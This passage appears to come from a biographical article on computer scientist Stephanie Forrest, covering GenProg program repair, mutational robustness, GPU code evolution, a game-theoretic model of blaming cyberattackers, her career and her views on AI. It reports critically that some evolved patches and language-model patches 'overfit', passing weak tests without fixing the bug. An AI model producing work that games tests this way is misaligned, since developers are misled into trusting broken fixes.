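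This is a reasonable argument about how to judge patches, and an emergency patch that loses a little-used feature may well be better than an open security hole. But it does not justify the 2012 result, because Qi and colleagues had a test case that exposed the fault in each patch they called incorrect. Martin Rinard, one of the four MIT researchers, complained in a letter to Communications of the ACM about a December 2019 article that the developers' websites still lacked the necessary corrections. In 2025 the project page, squaresLab's *Evolutionary Program Repair*, still listed the figure of 55 out of 105.

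Rinard's letter also shows the same problem in another repair system, Prophet. By his count, 36 of the 105 defects were deliberate changes to the programs, not bugs. Prophet, which he called the best system on the remaining 69, repaired 18 correctly, but its patches for another 21 passed the tests and were still wrong, a failure researchers now call overfitting. GenProg's lasting contribution was probably to show that automatic repair of large, ordinary programs was worth attempting. In their 2025 article, its inventors similarly rate the details of the algorithm below its value as an "existence proof". Companies later built their own repair tools, including Facebook's SapFix.

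### Mutational robustness

It is still odd that random edits to a program ever produce anything usable. In 1989 Forrest and Miller assumed that ordinary programs are brittle. Forrest told ASU News that a program turned out not to be the house of cards people think it is, ready to collapse if anyone touches it.

The evidence is in *Software Mutational Robustness* (2014), which Eric Schulte, another of Forrest's doctoral students, wrote with Fry and colleagues. They took programs that passed their tests, randomly deleted, copied or swapped pieces of code, and ran the tests again. A change is neutral if the program still passes every test, and a program's mutational robustness is the share of changes that are neutral. Across 22 programs with more than 150,000 lines of code, the average robustness was 36.8% and the lowest was 21.2%.

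Some neutral changes are easy to understand. Quicksort, a standard sorting method, splits a list in two and sorts each part separately. Swapping the order in which it sorts the parts changes what the computer does, but the list comes out the same.

Other changes may look neutral only because the tests are weak. If no test uses a feature, damage to it will go unnoticed. Schulte and colleagues found only a limited relation between robustness and coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. *GEVO*, a later paper by Liou, Wang and colleagues (2020), supports this finding and puts the neutral share at 20% to 40% even when researchers mutate only code that the tests run. But tests can run a line of code without checking its result. The libtiff tests, for example, ran plenty of code and would have accepted almost any image. The 36.8% figure is therefore best read as an upper limit on the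 share of harmless changes, and it is unclear how far below it the true share lies.

Software engineers had been making random changes to programs for over 30 years to find out how good their tests were. If a changed program still passed, they generally took this as a sign that a test was missing or that the program was equivalent to the original. Schulte and colleagues pointed out that the changed program may also do the job in a different but equally valid way. They planted bugs in 11 programs and generated 5,000 neutral variants of each, holding back the test that would reveal the bug. In eight of the programs, at least one variant passed that test. Somebody still has to find that variant among thousands, so they proposed running several variants side by side and comparing their behaviour. This extends Forrest's earlier idea of protecting computers by making them differ from one another.

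### Faster code for graphics processors

Neutral changes are also useful if they make a program faster. At Arizona State, Forrest worked with Jhe-Yu Liou, Carole-Jean Wu and Xiaodong Wang on GEVO, which evolves code for graphics processors. These chips run many calculations in parallel and do much of the computation in machine learning. Programmers who don't know the chip in detail often write unnecessarily slow code. For example, they may make parallel calculations wait for each other when they don't need to.

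GEVO edits the intermediate code that a compiler produces while translating source code into the chip's instructions. It keeps variants that pass the tests and favours the fastest. On 13 standard programs, Liou and colleagues measured an average speedup of 49% over code that the compiler had already fully optimised, and 412% in the best case. Allowing errors of up to 1% in the output raised the average only to 51%.

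The gains on machine learning code were also large. A program for recognising handwritten digits ran 3.24 times as fast and one for predicting incomes ran 2.93 times as fast, both with no loss of accuracy. An image classifier ran 1.79 times as fast and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. These speedups are for the parts of the programs that run on the graphics processor.

Some of the improvements came from removing unnecessary waiting and redundant writes to memory. Deleting code when no test failed without it was GenProg's major weakness, but here it is often what the user wants. The tests matter just as much, though, because a waiting step may prevent an error that occurs only with certain timing, and an ordinary test could easily miss that error.

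### Recent work

Forrest's group still works on repair. In 2023 she, Joseph Renzullo and Weimer published a method that combines random mutation with online learning, which adjusts the search as results come in. She has also published work on fixing security holes in programs available only in compiled form, and on speeding up bioinformatics programs and the COVID-19 model SIMCoV on graphics processors. The Biodesign Center for Biocomputation, Security and Society lists another project, PREP, which prepares programs before repair begins.

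Patches can now also come from language models, which are trained on large amounts of code and can directly write fixes that include code found nowhere in the faulty program. In their 2025 article, Le Goues and colleagues found this less surprising than the success of random mutation, since programming languages have smaller vocabularies and simpler grammar than human ones. Researchers still use tests to judge the results, so a model's patch can overfit just as GenProg's did. Le Goues's team saw a bigger change in programmers' attitudes. The industry used to believe that developers would not tolerate tools that were often wrong, but developers the team had spoken to recently seemed willing to correct slightly faulty suggestions from tools such as ChatGPT. The team cited a 2024 study in which correct suggestions helped people debug programs much more than overfitted ones hindered them. They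 expected training developers to assess patches to become increasingly important.

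## Where has she taught, led and advised, and what has she said about AI?

Forrest did most of her work on computer immunology and built GenProg at the University of New Mexico, where she spent 27 years. Forrest's curriculum vitae from 2022 lists these main posts since 1990:

| Years | Institution | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–2017 | University of New Mexico | Assistant professor, associate professor from 1994, full professor from 1999; chair of computer science 2006–2011 |
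| Since 1990 | Santa Fe Institute | External faculty; interim vice president for academic affairs 1999–2000; co-chair of the Science Board 2010–2013 |
| 2013–2014 | US Department of State | Senior science advisor for cyber policy |
| Since 2017 | Arizona State University | Professor of computer science; founding director of the Biodesign Center for Biocomputation, Security and Society |

At New Mexico she also had an appointment in the biology department from 2001, and she chaired the computer science department for most of the time her group was developing GenProg. Some of her largest grants were for biology. For example, she was an investigator on a $10.1 million centre for evolutionary and theoretical immunology, which the National Institutes of Health funded from 2003 to 2008.

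External faculty at the Santa Fe Institute keep their jobs elsewhere and come to work with people from other fields. Forrest was more closely involved twice, during her year as interim vice president and as a part-time research professor from 2003 to 2006. While interim vice president, she was also an investigator on a National Science Foundation grant that paid for physics graduate students to work at the institute.

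The Arizona centre has a similar purpose on a smaller scale. Campbell describes it as carrying ideas between biology and computer science, with a focus on malicious behaviour in complex systems. One of its more unusual projects, which Forrest led from 2021, was on protecting the wastewater data that epidemiologists can use to track a community's health. Such data raise questions about privacy. She was still directing the centre in February 2026, when ASU News profiled her.

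### Cyber policy

Forrest served at the State Department as a Jefferson Science Fellow, under a scheme that brings in academics as advisers for a year. According to her 2017 curriculum vitae, she was in its office for communication and information policy. Her earlier work on policy questions included a 2011 paper with Hofmeyr and others that modelled ways to clean up malicious software across the internet.

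In 2015 she joined the board of the Computing Research Association, which represents university departments and laboratories in North America. She became chair of its government affairs committee a year later, and she still held both positions in May 2022.

After Forrest's year in Washington, the National Science Foundation gave her and Robert Axelrod about $200,000 to study policies for American leadership in cyberspace. Axelrod, a political scientist at Michigan, is best known for computer tournaments that explored how cooperation can arise among selfish players. Forrest, Axelrod and two younger researchers, one of them her doctoral student Benjamin Edwards, worked out when the victim of a cyberattack should name the attacker.

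Forrest told R&D World that, unlike with nuclear technology, it can be "extremely challenging to identify the party responsible" for a cyberattack. But victims sometimes keep quiet even when they know who attacked them. Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*, give the example of Syria, which was building a nuclear facility that Israel destroyed. Syria did not immediately acknowledge the attack, let alone blame Israel.

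In their "blame game", an attacker decides whether to attack, and the victim then decides whether to blame the attacker publicly. The attacker is "vulnerable" if blame would hurt it, perhaps because the victim can strike back or exposure would be embarrassing. The victim is "knowledgeable" if it can tell who attacked and whether the attacker is vulnerable.

Suppose the victim is unsure and puts the probability that the attacker is vulnerable at v. Blaming a vulnerable attacker brings the victim a gain g. Blaming an invulnerable one costs C, because the victim looks weak or provokes retaliation. Staying silent costs n, for instance in public anger at the lack of a response. Blaming is the better choice if

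v × g − (1 − v) × C > −n, or equivalently v > (C − n)/(g + C).

With g = 4, C = 6 and n = 1, the victim should blame the attacker if v is above 50%. If public anger raises n to 3, the threshold falls to 30%. The victim may then be right to make an accusation it would have been wrong to make before, even though it has learned nothing new about the attacker.

A vulnerable attacker makes a similar calculation. Let G be its gain from attacking, l its loss from blame, and k the probability it assigns to the victim being knowledgeable. If an unsure victim would stay silent, attacking is worthwhile only if G is greater than k × l. With G = 2 and l = 5, the attacker should not attack if k exceeds 40%.

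Together these choices lead to the following outcomes:

| Would blame hurt the attacker? | What the victim believes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Knows this or is confident of it | No attack if blame would cost the attacker more than it gains; otherwise attack and blame |
| Yes | Too unsure to blame | No attack if k × l is greater than G; otherwise attack without blame |
| No | Knows this | Attack; the victim blames only if silence would cost more |
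| No | Too unsure to blame | Attack without blame |
| No | Wrongly confident that it would | Attack and blame |

An attacker that cannot be hurt by blame will always attack, so the victim may do best to tolerate the attacks. The researchers most wanted policymakers to notice this result. The model also allows for pointless accusations. In 2016 the United States publicly blamed Russia for hacking the Democratic National Committee, even though President Obama doubted that public shaming would work. Edwards and colleagues attribute the accusation to growing public pressure, which had made silence too damaging.

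They also found that unequal ability to trace attacks is dangerous. A country that cannot trace attacks, and doubts that its rival is vulnerable, is likely to become a victim. It may attack first because it has little to lose. Peace would be more stable if both sides could trace attacks well.

Edwards and colleagues add that a victim rarely benefits from improving its own ability to trace attacks. This is hard to reconcile with their list of outcomes. An attacker might stand to lose more from blame than it gains from attacking, but expect the victim to be too unsure to blame it. If the victim becomes confident, and the attacker knows this, the attack is no longer worthwhile. Better tracing could well deter such an attacker, though it would be useless against an invulnerable one.

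The model covers a single attack and includes all later consequences in the costs. Its historical examples illustrate it but do not test it, because nobody measured the costs before the decisions the model is supposed to explain. Edwards and colleagues accepted that governments would find the quantities hard to estimate and offered the game as a guide to which questions to ask.

### Students and postdoctoral researchers

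Forrest had supervised 24 completed doctorates by May 2022, and ASU News put the number at 26 in February 2026. Her former students work in both biology and computing. (The posts below are those on Forrest's curriculum vitae in 2022.)

Derek Smith, who built the model of repeated influenza vaccination, was a professor of zoology at Cambridge. Mihaela Zavolan, who published as Mihaela Oprea when she was a student, wrote her thesis on how the body's antibody repertoire could be optimised to recognise pathogens. She became a professor of bioinformatics at Basel. Gabriela Barrantes, who led the work on giving each program its own instruction set, was chair of computer science at the University of Costa Rica.

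Fernando Esponda, at the Instituto Tecnológico Autónomo de México, used negative selection differently. His thesis was on negative databases, which store a compressed description of everything that is *not* in a collection. A user can easily check whether a record belongs to the collection, but a thief should find it very hard to list all the records.

Josh Karlin, who went to Google, worked on the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to exchange routes for internet traffic. A network can divert traffic by announcing a false route, by mistake or on purpose. In 2006 Karlin, Jennifer Rexford and Forrest proposed that routers should be slow to adopt unfamiliar routes, to give people time to notice a problem. Somayaji's pH had used delay in much the same way.

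Of Forrest's postdoctoral researchers, Melanie Moses has probably collaborated with her the longest. Moses became a professor at New Mexico, and the two were working together on the search behaviour of biological systems a decade before SIMCoV.

Forrest also supervises undergraduates. Sameera Shah, a computer science student at Arizona State, told ASU News that she was working on automated program repair, which she thought Forrest had worked on 15 or 20 years earlier.

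### Honours

In 1991 the National Science Foundation named Forrest a Presidential Young Investigator. The award included $500,000 over five years to study computational aspects of the immune system, a subject on which she had then published little.

Her most prominent award is the Allen Newell Award, which recognises careers that have breadth within computer science or connect it to other disciplines. Forrest lists it under 2012, but the University of New Mexico's *ACM AAAI Allen Newell Award* (2013) dates it to 2011. It was the 2011 award, which the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) announced in April 2012 and planned to present that June. ACM (2012) cited work that spans nearly everything she had done since the early 1990s: detecting abnormal behaviour in computers, vaccine design, the replication of viruses, software repair and diversity as a defence.

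In 2013 she gave the Santa Fe Institute's three Stanislaw Ulam Lectures. They covered evolving programs, cyberdefence and immunology, and models of computer networks. She became a Fellow of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers in 2015.

Forrest was a Regents Professor at the University of New Mexico from 2012 until she left in 2017. The Arizona Board of Regents approved her for the same title at Arizona State University in November 2025, according to ASU News' *ASU names 4 Regents Professors for 2026* (2025). Arizona State credits her with about 220 publications and 45,000 citations. Her h-index is 83, meaning 83 of her publications have at least 83 citations each.

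### Her views on AI

Forrest has spoken about AI mainly as an advocate of evolutionary computation, the family of methods that includes genetic algorithms. She discussed it on a podcast with Risto Miikkulainen of the University of Texas at Austin, according to Arizona State University's *Forrest featured on AI podcast* (2020). A few months later the two published *A biological perspective on evolutionary computation* (2021), which examines why simulated evolution still achieves so much less than biological evolution.

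Miikkulainen and Forrest wrote that deep learning needs examples with known answers, while an evolutionary search needs only a way to score its attempts, so it can find solutions nobody has thought of. This contrast is slightly oversimplified, because reinforcement learning also works from scores and often uses deep networks. But it explains why they expected evolution to be most useful in engineering, where testing a design is often easier than thinking of one.

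They compared the two kinds of evolution on six features. For three of them, they thought that more computing power and richer simulated environments would take researchers a long way:

- open-endedness, or the capacity to keep producing new and more complex forms;
- balancing several goals at once, as an animal must divide its effort between finding food and protecting its young;
- co-evolution, in which populations adapt to each other.

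Miikkulainen and Forrest saw a problem with the small populations and strong selection used in most evolutionary programs, which make neutral and slightly harmful mutations disappear almost at once. In nature, such mutations can survive long enough to become the basis of a later improvement. They recommended larger populations, weaker selection and longer runs, similar to the advice that came out of the royal road experiments.

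Another difference is how genes relate to the finished product. A programmer evolving a neural network often makes the genome a list of the network's connection strengths. An animal's genes instead regulate one another, and its cells respond to each other and to their surroundings as the body grows. Miikkulainen and Forrest thought that indirect methods would be necessary to reach biological complexity, but acknowledged that those tried so far often performed no better than direct ones.

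They considered major transitions the hardest problem. At several points in the history of life, separate units joined into a larger one, took on specialised roles and lost the ability to reproduce alone, as when single cells gave rise to multicellular organisms. Evolutionary programs can do something similar only if a person arranges it. In one project, researchers evolved networks that made virtual creatures run, turn and hit. They then used these networks as parts to evolve pursuit, evasion and attack, and used those in turn to evolve a choice between fighting and fleeing. The creatures' behaviour became more complex, but the researchers had planned each new level. Copying nature more closely would not be enough, because biologists can describe the major transitions but cannot yet explain in detail how they happened.

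Forrest and Miikkulainen wrote that evolved cyberdefence systems "do not come close" to the capabilities of the natural immune system. They also mentioned evolved repairs that exploit a weak set of tests without fixing the bug. They remarked that nature has no distinction between exploiting a test and solving the problem, since an organism that survives and reproduces has succeeded, however it did so.

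Despite these reservations, she said in *Cyber-evolution*, an ASU News article about the paper, that evolutionary computation was "poised to provide the next generation of advances in AI". She was right that vast computing resources would matter, but most of the advances since then have come from large language models. Their developers train them mainly by gradient descent, which calculates how to adjust a network's connections to reduce its errors and doesn't need a population of competing networks.

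Researchers have also combined evolution with these models. *Fully Autonomous Programming using Iterative Multi-Agent Debugging with Large Language Models* (2025) discusses several attempts, including Evolution through Large Models, in which a language model makes the mutations. The model's changes are more likely to make sense than GenProg's random ones. In another attempt, the model rewrites the evolutionary algorithm itself. Researchers are also using the combination for program repair, as in *Semantic Evolution over Populations for LLM-Guided Automated Program Repair* (2026), which cites the original GenProg paper. Her forecast looks wrong about which method would lead, but she had good reason to think that generating variants and keeping the best would remain useful.

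In April 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, Forrest publicly discussed the opportunities and threats of AI with Moses and the physicist Cris Moore in Santa Fe. The topics included bias and whether AI understands ideas, according to Arizona State University's *Forrest explores AI pros and cons on expert panel* (2023). She does not appear to have published a detailed position on AI safety or regulation.

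In her most recent broad claim, she told ASU News in 2026 that she was convinced software and computing are "becoming more like biology over time". As one piece of evidence, she cited the mutational robustness that programs share with living things. The similarity is real, even allowing for weak tests, but showing a trend would require comparing the robustness of older and newer programs.
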